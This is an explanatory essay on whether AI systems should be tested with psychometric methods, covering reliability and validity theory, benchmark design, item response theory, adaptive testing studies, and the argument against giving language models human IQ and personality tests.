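# Should AI systems be evaluated with the methods of human psychometrics?

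## How people are tested and how AI systems are tested

Psychometrics is the science of building tests for people and showing what the scores mean. It developed around school exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, and its practitioners have worked for more than a century on how to tell a good test from a bad one. AI developers test their systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some researchers want to apply psychometric methods to AI systems. Others think that those methods do not fit AI systems, or that benchmarks can serve their purpose without them.

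The proposal can mean two things. One is to take a test written for people, such as a personality questionnaire or a university entrance exam, and give it to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text). The other is to write new questions for language models and use psychometric methods to find out whether the scores mean anything. Someone can want either without the other. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems, and call for AI-specific tests based on the measurement theory behind the human ones. Conversely, a law firm may want to know how a language model does on the bar exam because the exam covers the law the firm needs, without doing any psychometric analysis.

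### Scores, errors and reliability

A reading exam for fifteen-year-olds might have 50 questions about short passages. Each separately scored question is called an item. The attribute the examiners want to learn about, reading ability, is called the construct. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the students' answers. Reliability concerns whether a student would get about the same score on another day, with other passages of the same kind. Validity concerns whether the score supports what the school wants to conclude from it, for instance that the student can cope with next year's textbooks.

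Classical test theory, the oldest of the field's main statistical models, deals with reliability. It splits the observed score X into a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that a student would get over endless repetitions of the exam with equivalent passages, supposing that nothing stuck in memory from one round to the next. The error is whatever moved one particular sitting above or below that average, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Errors average out to zero and have no correlation with true scores, so the variance of the scores in a group of students (the average squared distance from the group's mean) splits in the same way:

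Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores, Var(T) / Var(X).

Suppose that the scores of a whole year group have a variance of 100, of which 84 comes from true scores and 16 from error. The reliability is 84/100, or 0.84. The typical error is the square root of 16, or 4 points, so if errors follow a bell curve, a student with a true score of 30 will score between about 22 and 38 in 95 sittings out of 100. A two-point gap between two students is therefore weak evidence that their true scores differ. An examiner can't observe true scores but can estimate their share of the variance by giving the same students two equivalent versions of the exam. The errors on the two versions are unrelated, so only the true scores can make the results correlate, and the correlation between the versions equals the reliability.

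Longer exams are more reliable. Doubling the number of items doubles every true score, which multiplies the true-score variance by four, from 84 to 336. The errors of the two halves partly cancel, so the error variance only doubles, from 16 to 32, and reliability rises to 336/368, or about 0.91. Reliability depends as much on the group as on the exam. In a selective school, where true scores might have a variance of 16 instead of 84, the original exam has a reliability of 16/32, or 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems, so a benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones very well can still be unreliable for ranking the top five.

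None of this shows that the exam measures reading. If every passage came from the sports pages, sports fans would score higher every time they took it. Because this advantage repeats, it would be part of the true score, which is "true" only in the sense of being stable over repetitions, and it could even increase reliability. Classical test theory also works mainly with total scores, whereas item response theory, a later family of models, relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the properties of each item.

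### What makes a score valid

The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". On this early view, the examiner picks a criterion, an outcome outside the test such as next year's grades, and checks how well the scores predict it. This works only if there is a criterion worth predicting. There is none for anxiety or creativity, and the obvious one for reading ability, teachers' opinions of who reads well, may be no better a measure than the test itself.

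*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) offered a way to validate a test without a trusted criterion. In its hypothetical example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use this correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. A psychologist who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, though, must consider that it might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students might sweat over bad grades. More data can decide between the two explanations. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims,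 which would be odd if the test measured ambition.

The paper calls such a web of predictions a nomological network, a set of laws that link constructs to one another and to things that anyone can observe. A construct has as much meaning as its network gives it, and the claim that a test measures the construct gains support as the predictions come true. The method's inventors admitted that when two tests of the same supposed construct fail to correlate, the failure alone doesn't show whether one of the tests or the idea of the construct is wrong. Even when the predictions come true, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated" to be correct.

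Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", which, taken literally, excludes machines. But their account of how theory links different measurements is more permissive. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two by entirely different operations, because one theory ties both measurements to the same quantity. By that reasoning, a test for people and a different test for machines could measure the same construct if a strong enough theory connected them. That condition is hard to meet because psychology, as Cronbach and Meehl conceded, "works with crude, half-explicit formulations", which are much less developed than the theory of heat.

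Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined the kinds of validity that earlier writers had distinguished into one overall judgment. Messick treated validity as a property of what the scores mean and how people act on them, rather than of the test itself, because a score depends on the items, whoever is answering and the circumstances. Whether scores keep their meaning from one population to another is a persistent empirical question, and measurement invariance is the formal condition for one part of it. Messick also described two ways in which a test goes wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow, like a reading exam without any fiction. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as when a child already knows the passage by heart and answers without reading it. Language models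 can gain a similar advantage from contamination, the presence of test items in their training data.

More controversially, he counted the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence, but he distinguished policy problems from flaws in the test. If one group of students scores lower because its members read less well, the school has a policy problem and the exam may be sound. The exam is at fault if they score lower because its questions use slang they have never heard.

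Messick's scheme is broad and hard to apply. Michael Kane, who had worked on the difficulty since the early 1990s, made it more manageable by treating validation as the checking of an argument. In the version that Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out, the tester writes down every inference that leads from the answers to the decision and then examines each in turn. For the reading exam the chain might run as follows:

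1. The marks reflect the quality of the answers.
2. The score on these 50 items stands for performance on all items of the kind.
3. Performance on such items goes with reading outside the exam room.
4. Students below the pass mark gain more from extra lessons than from moving up with their class.

If the fourth step fails, so does the argument for holding students back, but the same scores may still show how well a district's pupils read.

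*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this definition, researchers should study the process by which the attribute produces the answers, not correlations with other attributes.

The disagreement has practical consequences when the test-taker is a machine. Suppose a language model scores 45 out of 50 on the reading exam. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the exam measures models' reading ability only if models have such an ability and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. To establish this, someone would have to study how models arrive at their answers. An argument of Kane's kind can address a narrower question, such as whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes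 when they summarise insurance claims. A company could answer that question without deciding whether a model reads.

### The 2014 Standards

Three American bodies jointly publish the main guidance on testing in the United States: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). In AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. This is close to Messick and Kane and some way from Borsboom, and it makes the common phrase "the validity of the test" a mistake. The document distinguishes five kinds of evidence, which for the reading exam would come to roughly this:

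- Test content. Experts compare the passages and questions with a written description of the reading that the exam should cover.
- Response processes. Examiners ask students how they reached their answers, or record response times and eye movements, to see whether they read the passage or guessed from the wording of the options.
- Internal structure. If reading is a single ability, students who do well on some items should tend to do well on the rest. Here examiners also look for differential item functioning, meaning items that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability.
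- Relations to other variables. Scores should go closely with other measures of reading and less closely with, say, arithmetic, and they should predict whatever criterion the school cares about.
- Consequences of testing. Examiners check whether the promised benefits arrive, and whether any harm traces back to a flaw in the exam.

A given use of a test does not need all five kinds of evidence. For example, a claim that scores predict grades does not require evidence that the items sample a curriculum, or vice versa. More important for AI, the developer of a test must support its intended uses, and anyone who proposes a different use must supply the evidence for it. A researcher who gives a language model a questionnaire for adults and interprets the result as personality has proposed a different use.

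The 2014 edition is still current, and AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files* include nothing later. In June 2024, the three bodies announced a committee to revise the text in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on the proposed changes at AERA's 2026 meeting. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues reported that some NCME members wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation.

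### How a benchmark works

Benchmarks have a different origin. Engineers wanted to compare systems cheaply and on equal terms, so they used fixed sets of items with known answers. Developers run each system on every item and record the results in a table, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls a response matrix. It has one row for each system and one column for each item, and each cell usually holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. A system's score is the average of its row, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by score. Most benchmarks are static, so the items stay the same and each system takes them once. The results are easy to reproduce, but items can leak into training data, and systems eventually get nearly all of them right.

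Psychometric methods were developed for tests with many test-takers and few items. A large school exam has thousands of test-takers and perhaps 50 items. AI benchmarks tend to have more items than systems tested. In the chapter's inventory, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 12,257 items and results for 48 models. SWE-bench Verified, in which systems resolve real reported software problems, has 500 items and results for 134 systems. CyBench, a set of computer-security challenges, has 40 items and results for 8 systems.

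With AI systems, it is not obvious what counts as the test-taker. In tasks such as repairing software, a model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and handles its errors. The scaffold contributes to the result, so a row in the table describes the model and scaffold together, and any "ability" estimated from it is partly the scaffold's. Testing conditions also affect scores. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presents the same tasks in two formats, and the same model gets different scores under each.

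An average score also depends on how much each subject counts. MMLU, a 2020 benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, as Sühr and colleagues point out. Suppose model A gets 90% of the chemistry questions and 60% of the law questions right, while model B gets 60% and 70%. Over all 2,066 questions, B scores higher, with 69% against 64%. If the two subject scores are averaged instead, A scores higher, with 75% against 65%. Makers of school exams decide these proportions in advance, from a description of what the exam should cover. When benchmark developers average over whatever questions they could find, the proportions depend on how many they happened to find in each subject.

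### From accuracy to intelligence

A benchmark score needs little validation as long as it means only "this share of these items right". It needs more when people claim more, and Sühr and colleagues give examples of how the claims grew. MNIST (1998), a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet (2009), a collection of labelled photographs, were presented as datasets or databases for checking a program's accuracy. The 2018 paper on GLUE, a set of language tasks, still referred to evaluating performance on existing tasks. The MMLU paper aimed to "measure knowledge acquired during pretraining", the first and longest stage of a model's training. By 2024, the MMLU-Pro paper was describing MMLU and two other benchmarks as means to "measure such general intelligence", which their creators had never claimed. A 2025 paper on a harder successor to BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks,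 likewise refers to "general reasoning".

Developers also began to test AI models with exams written for people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on American admissions tests, such as the SAT and the LSAT, with the distribution of human scores. The reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 contain similar tables. Other researchers gave language models intelligence tests and personality inventories.

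These hand-picked quotations show that prominent papers use the stronger wording, but not how common it is. The rise was also not steady, since the BIG-Bench paper (2022) made no claim about underlying abilities. AI researchers have long talked about intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes a 1968 definition by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, of AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The change is in what researchers claim a score measures. "General intelligence" is the name of a construct, and giving that name to an average over a fixed list of items does not make the average a measure of the construct.

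A few researchers saw the difficulty well before language models took human exams. In 2014, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed universal psychometrics, the measurement of cognitive abilities in any system that takes in information and acts on it, whether human, animal or machine. Hernández-Orallo also noted a paradox in definitions like Minsky's: the field had become very good at building systems that perform the tasks without having intelligence.

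Chollet attributed the paradox to how people and programs acquire skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and that learning is evidence of a general ability that would serve for other things. A chess program can owe its strength to its programmers' knowledge or to an enormous amount of training data. With enough of either, a developer can produce any level of skill, so the skill is not evidence of generality. In psychometric terms, this is an objection about response processes: the same performance supports a conclusion about a person but not about a program, because they acquired the skill differently. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. He published this definition with the Abstraction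 and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles designed to require little knowledge beyond what people have from birth. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the field had largely ignored the recommendations in Hernández-Orallo's long survey and book on the evaluation of AI, both published in 2017.

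## The case for adopting psychometric methods

Since Hernández-Orallo's survey, other researchers have argued that AI evaluation should adopt psychometric methods, by which they mostly mean the methods behind human tests rather than the tests themselves. They make two arguments. The first is that some test items reveal much more about a model than others, so a tester who knows which ones can learn more from fewer items. The second is that a tester who has measured a construct, an attribute that many tasks draw on, may be able to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried.

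### Items of unequal value

In *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that benchmark scores weight every test item equally, regardless of its value, and that running every item is expensive. Running one model through all of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, took more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors, or $10,000 in access fees. Two of the eight authors work at the Educational Testing Service, which makes the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate schools.

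Two items from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, show how much items can differ. In one, a 16-year-old on the school track team has lost 7 kg, keeps a diary of her calories and doesn't want to be overweight. The options are HIV infection, type 1 diabetes, hyperthyroidism and anorexia nervosa. Zhuang and colleagues estimated from language models' answers that even a model with very little medical ability would get this right 77% of the time. In the other, a 7-year-old girl has low blood counts and no radial bones in her forearms, and the question asks which cellular process her faulty gene normally supports. They estimated a 4% chance of a lucky answer to this item, and it separated strong models from weak ones more than twice as sharply as the first.

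Some test items make a benchmark score less accurate. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) studied how 161 systems answered 11,873 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They looked for items that better systems were more likely to get wrong, since that pattern suggests a mistake in the answer key. In the most extreme case, the question was "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", and the official answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased.

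*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, contain errors. For one question, the grading accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". In the paper's example, removing the faulty items raises DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and moves it from ninth place to second among eleven models. But discarding 8.8% of the items could raise the score to 88.7% at most, so removal alone can't account for the change. The example illustrates how bad items could distort a ranking, but it is poor evidence of how much they distorted this one.

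Zhuang and colleagues want testers to estimate test items' properties from models' answers, because the same item can be easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse. Few adults struggle to say whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, for example, but language models have answered this question incorrectly.

### The item response curve

In item response theory, each item has its own curve, P(θ), for the chance of a correct answer at ability θ. The version that Zhuang and colleagues use has three numbers for each item:

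P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, sets where the curve lies along the ability scale. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the curve rises. The guessing parameter, c, is the floor of the curve, the chance that a test-taker of very low ability gets the item right. By convention, θ = 0 is the average ability in the calibration sample, the models whose answers set the scale, and one unit is one standard deviation. A model at θ = 1.6 is therefore 1.6 standard deviations above that average.

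Take an item of difficulty 0 that nobody can guess. A model at θ = 0 passes it half the time. If a = 1, a model at θ = 1 passes it 73% of the time, and if a = 2, 88% of the time. If the item has four options and c = 0.25, the model at θ = 0 passes it 62.5% of the time, because it gets a quarter of the remaining cases right by luck. (Half the cases are failures without luck, and luck rescues a quarter of those.)

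Testers first fit the curves by finding the item properties and abilities that make the answers in the calibration sample's response matrix most probable. Whether AI data allow an accurate fit is disputed. For a new model, testers keep the curves fixed and find only the θ that best fits its answers.

Suppose a model answers three items without guessing, all with a = 1 and with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. It gets the two easier ones right and the hardest one wrong. For any θ, the probability of this pattern is the chance of passing the easiest item, times the chance of passing the middle one, times the chance of failing the hardest. This product is 0.27 at θ = 0, 0.33 at θ = 0.8 and 0.23 at θ = 2. It is highest when θ is about 0.8, so that is the estimate of θ. If the model had passed all three items, the product would keep growing with θ and there would be no finite estimate. Testers avoid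 this by combining the answers with a prior assumption that most models lie fairly near the average.

The estimate of a model's ability depends on which items it passed as well as how many, so testers can compare models that answered different items. Zhuang and colleagues imagine a medical model that scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another. The two percentages alone are hard to reconcile. If the benchmarks share some items, or if the same group of models has taken both, testers can place all the items on one scale and see whether the second benchmark is simply easier.

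### Choosing the next item

Fisher information measures how much the answer to an item narrows down θ:

I(θ) = [P′(θ)]² / [P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]

P′(θ) is the slope of the curve. A steep slope means that a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. The denominator is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, which is the noise that the tester has to see through. Without guessing, the slope equals aP(1 − P), and the formula reduces to

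I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, because the probability of a correct answer is then one half and the tester is least sure what the answer will be. Information also increases with the square of the item's discrimination, so doubling the discrimination makes a well-matched item four times as informative.

The total information is the sum of the information from each item, provided that the answers are independent for a given ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of this total, so a standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25. The table compares three items that a model cannot answer correctly by guessing.

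| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Such items needed at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 25 | 0.07 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 354 | 1.00 |

For an average model, 25 items like B provide as much information as 100 like A. An item like C is almost useless for this model because the tester knows in advance that the model has a 98% chance of failing it. For a model at θ = 2, C is the best of the three and B the worst. No single short list suits both models, which is the argument for an adaptive test. Guessing reduces the benefit. If B had four options and c = 0.25, its information at θ = 0 would drop from 1.0 to 0.6, and the tester would need 42 such items instead of 25.

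An adaptive test then runs as follows:

1. The program starts from θ = 0 and gives the model an item of about that difficulty.
2. It re-estimates θ from all the answers so far.
3. It computes the information of every unused item at the new estimate and gives the model the most informative one.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the standard error falls below a chosen limit, or until the model has answered a set maximum number of items.

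The GRE is adaptive, so people who do well on it often notice the questions getting harder. Truong and colleagues cite an adaptive reading test for human test-takers that needed 75 chosen items to reach a reliability of 0.9, compared with 125 randomly drawn items.

### Shortened benchmarks and adaptive tests

AI researchers first used these methods to analyse and shorten benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues ranked systems on small samples of SQuAD items and found that rankings by estimated ability were more stable from sample to sample than rankings by accuracy. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from its answers to 100 selected ones. Zhuang and colleagues report that *metabench* cut six benchmarks to 3% or less of their items and could still reconstruct the original scores. Both *tinyBenchmarks* and *metabench*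 gave every model the same reduced set of questions.

Recovering a benchmark's score from fewer items does not show that the benchmark is valid, because the short version measures whatever the full version measures. For example, ten well-chosen items from a reading exam with only sports passages may predict the full score very closely, including the advantage the exam gives sports fans.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) chose items separately for each model. They fitted curves without a guessing parameter to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Then they tested six other models, each at between 61 and 94 points during training, which let them track each model's improvement. They compared accuracy on random items, estimated ability on random items, and estimated ability on adaptively chosen items.

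They judged the procedures partly by "rank distance", the number of places between a model's predicted and actual ranks on a second benchmark meant to test the same thing. They also measured how much a model's score moves up and down during training relative to its overall change. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Measure | Procedure | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
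| Rank distance | Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Ability, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Zigzag | Accuracy, random items | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Ability, random items | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Ability, adaptive items | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The item response model accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in noise. With 500 items, the advantage in rank distance nearly disappears, but the one in noise remains. The 100-item lists from tinyBenchmarks scored 30.5 for zigzag, worse than random items, which supports critics' earlier finding that item response methods make results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed lists rather than to item response theory.

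Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. When Hofmann and colleagues let the program stop once it reached a chosen precision, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed length would have been too short or too long for part of the run. They call their rank-distance measure "validity", but it shows only that ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, agrees with MMLU, which could happen because the two benchmarks share a flaw.

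Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial, described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They used answers to five benchmarks from more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard. They discarded items that nearly every model passed and items that hardly correlated with the total score. Then they fitted three-parameter curves to the answers of 90% of the models and tested the procedure on the rest. Their program picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid reusing the same few. Each test has at least 30 items and at most 500, and between those limits it stops when the standard error falls to a set level of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

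At the strictest limit, the program needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it needed 48 items and the difference was 0.064, compared with 0.103 for 100 random items.

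Li and colleagues describe the saving as up to 90% of the items. Most of that saving comes from testing on a sample instead of the full benchmark, since 100 random items are already less than 2% of HellaSwag. Adaptive tests averaging 30 to 70 items reconstructed plain accuracy about as closely as 100 random items did, a saving nearer to the one in the human reading test. On WinoGrande, which asks what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the reconstructed accuracy was off by about 0.05 with either adaptive or random items. A plain average over 100 random items would be off by at most about 0.04, whatever the AI system's true accuracy, so the statistical model seems to have made the estimate slightly worse there.

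The case for adaptive tests would be modest if testers wanted only accuracy, but Li and colleagues argue that ability is the better quantity to report. In their example, two models both score 83.3% on WinoGrande but have estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the hard items and the other on the easy ones. Between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, although ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models. More persuasively, when they split each benchmark in half at random, the two halves agreed better on the ability ranking than on the accuracy ranking. The correlation between halves rose from 0.943 to 0.981 on WinoGrande, though by only 0.002 on HellaSwag. This greater agreement makes the ability ranking more reliable, but the ranking could still be measuring the wrong thing.

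Other researchers are extending the approach. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test of medical knowledge that researchers tried on 38 models. It also proposes fitting the curves to the probabilities that models assign to their answers, as well as to whether those answers are correct.

### Why methods made for people might work on AI systems

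Zhuang and colleagues offer three reasons to expect these methods to transfer to AI systems. The first is that the statistical theory of estimation applies whatever produces the answers. Testing a person or a machine means estimating an unknown number, θ, from noisy answers, and AI systems produce considerable noise. When they asked ChatGPT the same question five times, it gave four different answers, one of which was right. As the number of items grows, though, the estimate converges on the true θ and its variance shrinks in proportion.

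This is correct if the answers follow the curves, but the theorem can't establish that they do. A computer can fit curves and abilities to almost any table of ones and zeros. Zhuang and colleagues ran two trials on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. One was a simulation that generated answers from the fitted curves, so it assumed that answers follow them. In that trial, an adaptive test needed at most 20% of the items to match the precision of a random selection. In the other, which used the real answers of 20 language models, the adaptive test needed about 60% of the items to reach its best agreement with the ranking on the full benchmark. The two trials measured success differently, so the curves' poor fit to the real answers may explain only part of the gap.

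Li and colleagues tested how well their curves fit the data, using an index on which values below 0.05 are good and values up to 0.08 are acceptable. The curves scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on the five benchmarks. By their calculation, the statistical model behind tinyBenchmarks, which estimates up to 15 abilities from the answers of only 395 systems, fits extremely badly. Yet Maia Polo and colleagues had used that model to reproduce leaderboard results from small samples. Good predictions of benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the measurement model is right. Good fit is better evidence, but it doesn't show what θ stands for. To meet the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, researchers would still have to show that θ corresponds to an attribute that causes the answers.

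Zhuang and colleagues also argue for psychometric methods on the grounds that benchmark items are related. A model that solves some algebra problems will probably solve similar ones, so a tester can leave many of them out. Relations between whole benchmarks are also useful. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a method of predicting a model's missing scores on 133 benchmarks from its known scores.

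Item response theory requires that items be related only through the ability they measure. If ten questions share a template, a model that has learned the template will pass all ten, and a tester who adds up their information will count nearly the same evidence ten times. Li and colleagues checked for such links by measuring how strongly pairs of items still correlated after accounting for ability. The average correlation was close to zero, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs exceeded a common warning level, which is reassuring about benchmarks as a whole.

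Their standard errors nevertheless look too small. If they were accurate, tests that stop at a standard error of 0.1 would differ from the full-benchmark estimate by about 0.08 on average. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the differences were almost twice that. One cause could be remaining links between items. Another could be errors in the fitted curves, since a program that selects highly discriminating items will favour those whose discrimination was overestimated. *Enough Is Enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes correcting for linked items by deflating the total information as the number of items grows.

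Zhuang and colleagues' last reason is that AI systems resemble one another. Most language models share an architecture (the transformer), a training task (predicting the next word) and probably much of their training data, just as people have similar brains and learn in similar ways. Zhuang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ye and colleagues used records of earlier models to predict how models would perform in new configurations, and explained more than 95% of the variation in results. If models follow common patterns, curves fitted to some should hold for others.

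Researchers have tested this reason most directly, and the results depend on how different the new models are. Li and colleagues withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which has an unusual architecture, and fitted curves for ARC to the rest. Accuracy estimates for the withheld models were off by about 0.044, compared with about 0.033 when they withheld models at random. They also fitted curves to models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping limit, the average difference in ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126, which is still usable for coarse comparisons.

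Later models are not always stronger, though, and predicting a full benchmark score from a few items is less accurate when they are. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of making such predictions across 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, fitting a regression on randomly chosen items to predict the rest beat most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger than those used to build the predictor, every method became markedly less accurate, and few did better than a simple baseline. In an early version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that prediction fails "just when it is most needed: at the evaluation frontier".

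Hofmann and colleagues identify a related problem with adaptive tests. If no model in the calibration sample has solved an item, the fitting procedure can't determine whether the item is slightly or far too hard for them, so it gives all such items the same top difficulty. A model stronger than the whole sample soon reaches those items, and the program then has no good basis for choosing between them. They recommend refitting the curves regularly with new models. That works for the thousands of models behind the frontier, but a developer with the strongest model has no comparable systems to use for refitting. Truong and colleagues consider filling gaps in a response matrix a largely solved problem, and cite an adaptive method that came within 2% of the full score on 22 benchmarks using 1% to 18% of the items. But the results of Zhang and colleagues indicate that this holds only for models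 that resemble those already in the matrix.

Zhuang and colleagues call their evidence on reliability and validity preliminary. They leave open whether psychometric principles can fully apply to AI or whether the field needs a new discipline, "Machine Psychometrics". They also suggest adapting formats from human psychology to measure models' attitudes and biases, for example by asking a model how strongly it agrees that it takes pride in improving over time. This goes further than the evidence on ability tests can support and comes close to borrowing the human tests themselves.

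### Constructs that predict and explain

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, a 2023 preprint that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2026, Wang, Jiang, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate human tests from psychometric methods more sharply. They warn against assuming that AI systems have human traits and propose to look for the constructs that AI systems do have, "be they human-like or not".

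Proponents argue that nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a general-purpose system to do. A company can test driving software on driving, but it can't test a general medical assistant on every request a doctor might make, and a high score on one set of medical questions doesn't show how the assistant will handle others. If a few constructs, such as clinical reasoning and communication, underlie performance across medical tasks, evaluators could measure those and predict performance on tasks outside the test. Measuring constructs would also help explain failures. A model that fails at navigating a building, recognising a rotated shape and drawing an engine might have a single weakness in spatial reasoning.

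Wang and colleagues divide psychometric evaluation into three stages. Researchers first identify the constructs, either by asking experts what a task requires or by looking for patterns in existing scores. They then write test items that each depend on one construct and as little as possible on others, and score them with item response theory. Finally, they validate the test by checking that scores are stable, agree with other measures of the same construct and predict an outcome such as user satisfaction. Researchers may have to redefine a human construct for AI systems. For example, psychologists usually include awareness of one's own emotions in emotional intelligence, but Wang and colleagues would drop that part for AI systems and keep the ability to recognise and respond to other people's emotions.

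They write that if a system excels in the right constructs, testers could "confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant", even in kinds of practice that don't exist yet. Their evidence that constructs predict later outcomes comes from studies of people, in whom cognitive ability predicts school grades and personality predicts health and job satisfaction. For AI systems they cite a factor analysis, a method of finding a few underlying dimensions in many correlated scores. It reduced the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks to three dimensions: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These accounted for much of the variation between models. But a summary of those scores explains little until it predicts results on other tasks. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the three dimensions have hardly any network of predictions around them.

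Some later research offers early evidence that suggests psychometric ability estimates capture something more general than skill at one set of items. Li and colleagues ranked models by estimated ability on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.738, compared with 0.504 for rankings by accuracy. For MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions, the correlation was 0.904 by ability and 0.439 by accuracy. However, these results still compare one benchmark with another on closely related material. Wang and colleagues want measured constructs to predict performance on unfamiliar work outside any benchmark. Testing that requires a criterion of the kind they recommend, such as whether users of the higher-scoring system are more satisfied.

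Wang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that it isn't clear what counts as one test-taker. A language model can adopt different personas on request, and its answers may change with the wording of the prompt. Developers also fine-tune models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. Wang and colleagues ask whether a fine-tuned model is still the same "person", and whether a model under several personas is one test-taker or many. They tentatively suggest treating the versions as one test-taker if their scores vary little and as a population if they vary a lot, perhaps with human variation as the yardstick. The choice affects any estimate of reliability, because a gap between two personas' scores is treated as signal if they count as two test-takers and as error if they count as one.

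## The case against giving AI systems tests made for people

In a paper posted in 2025 and revised for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Sühr and colleagues accept much of the case for psychometric methods but object to giving a language model an IQ test. They argue that people make an "ontological error" when they conclude that a model has intelligence or a personality in the human sense because it scores well on an intelligence test or gives a steady profile on a personality questionnaire. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

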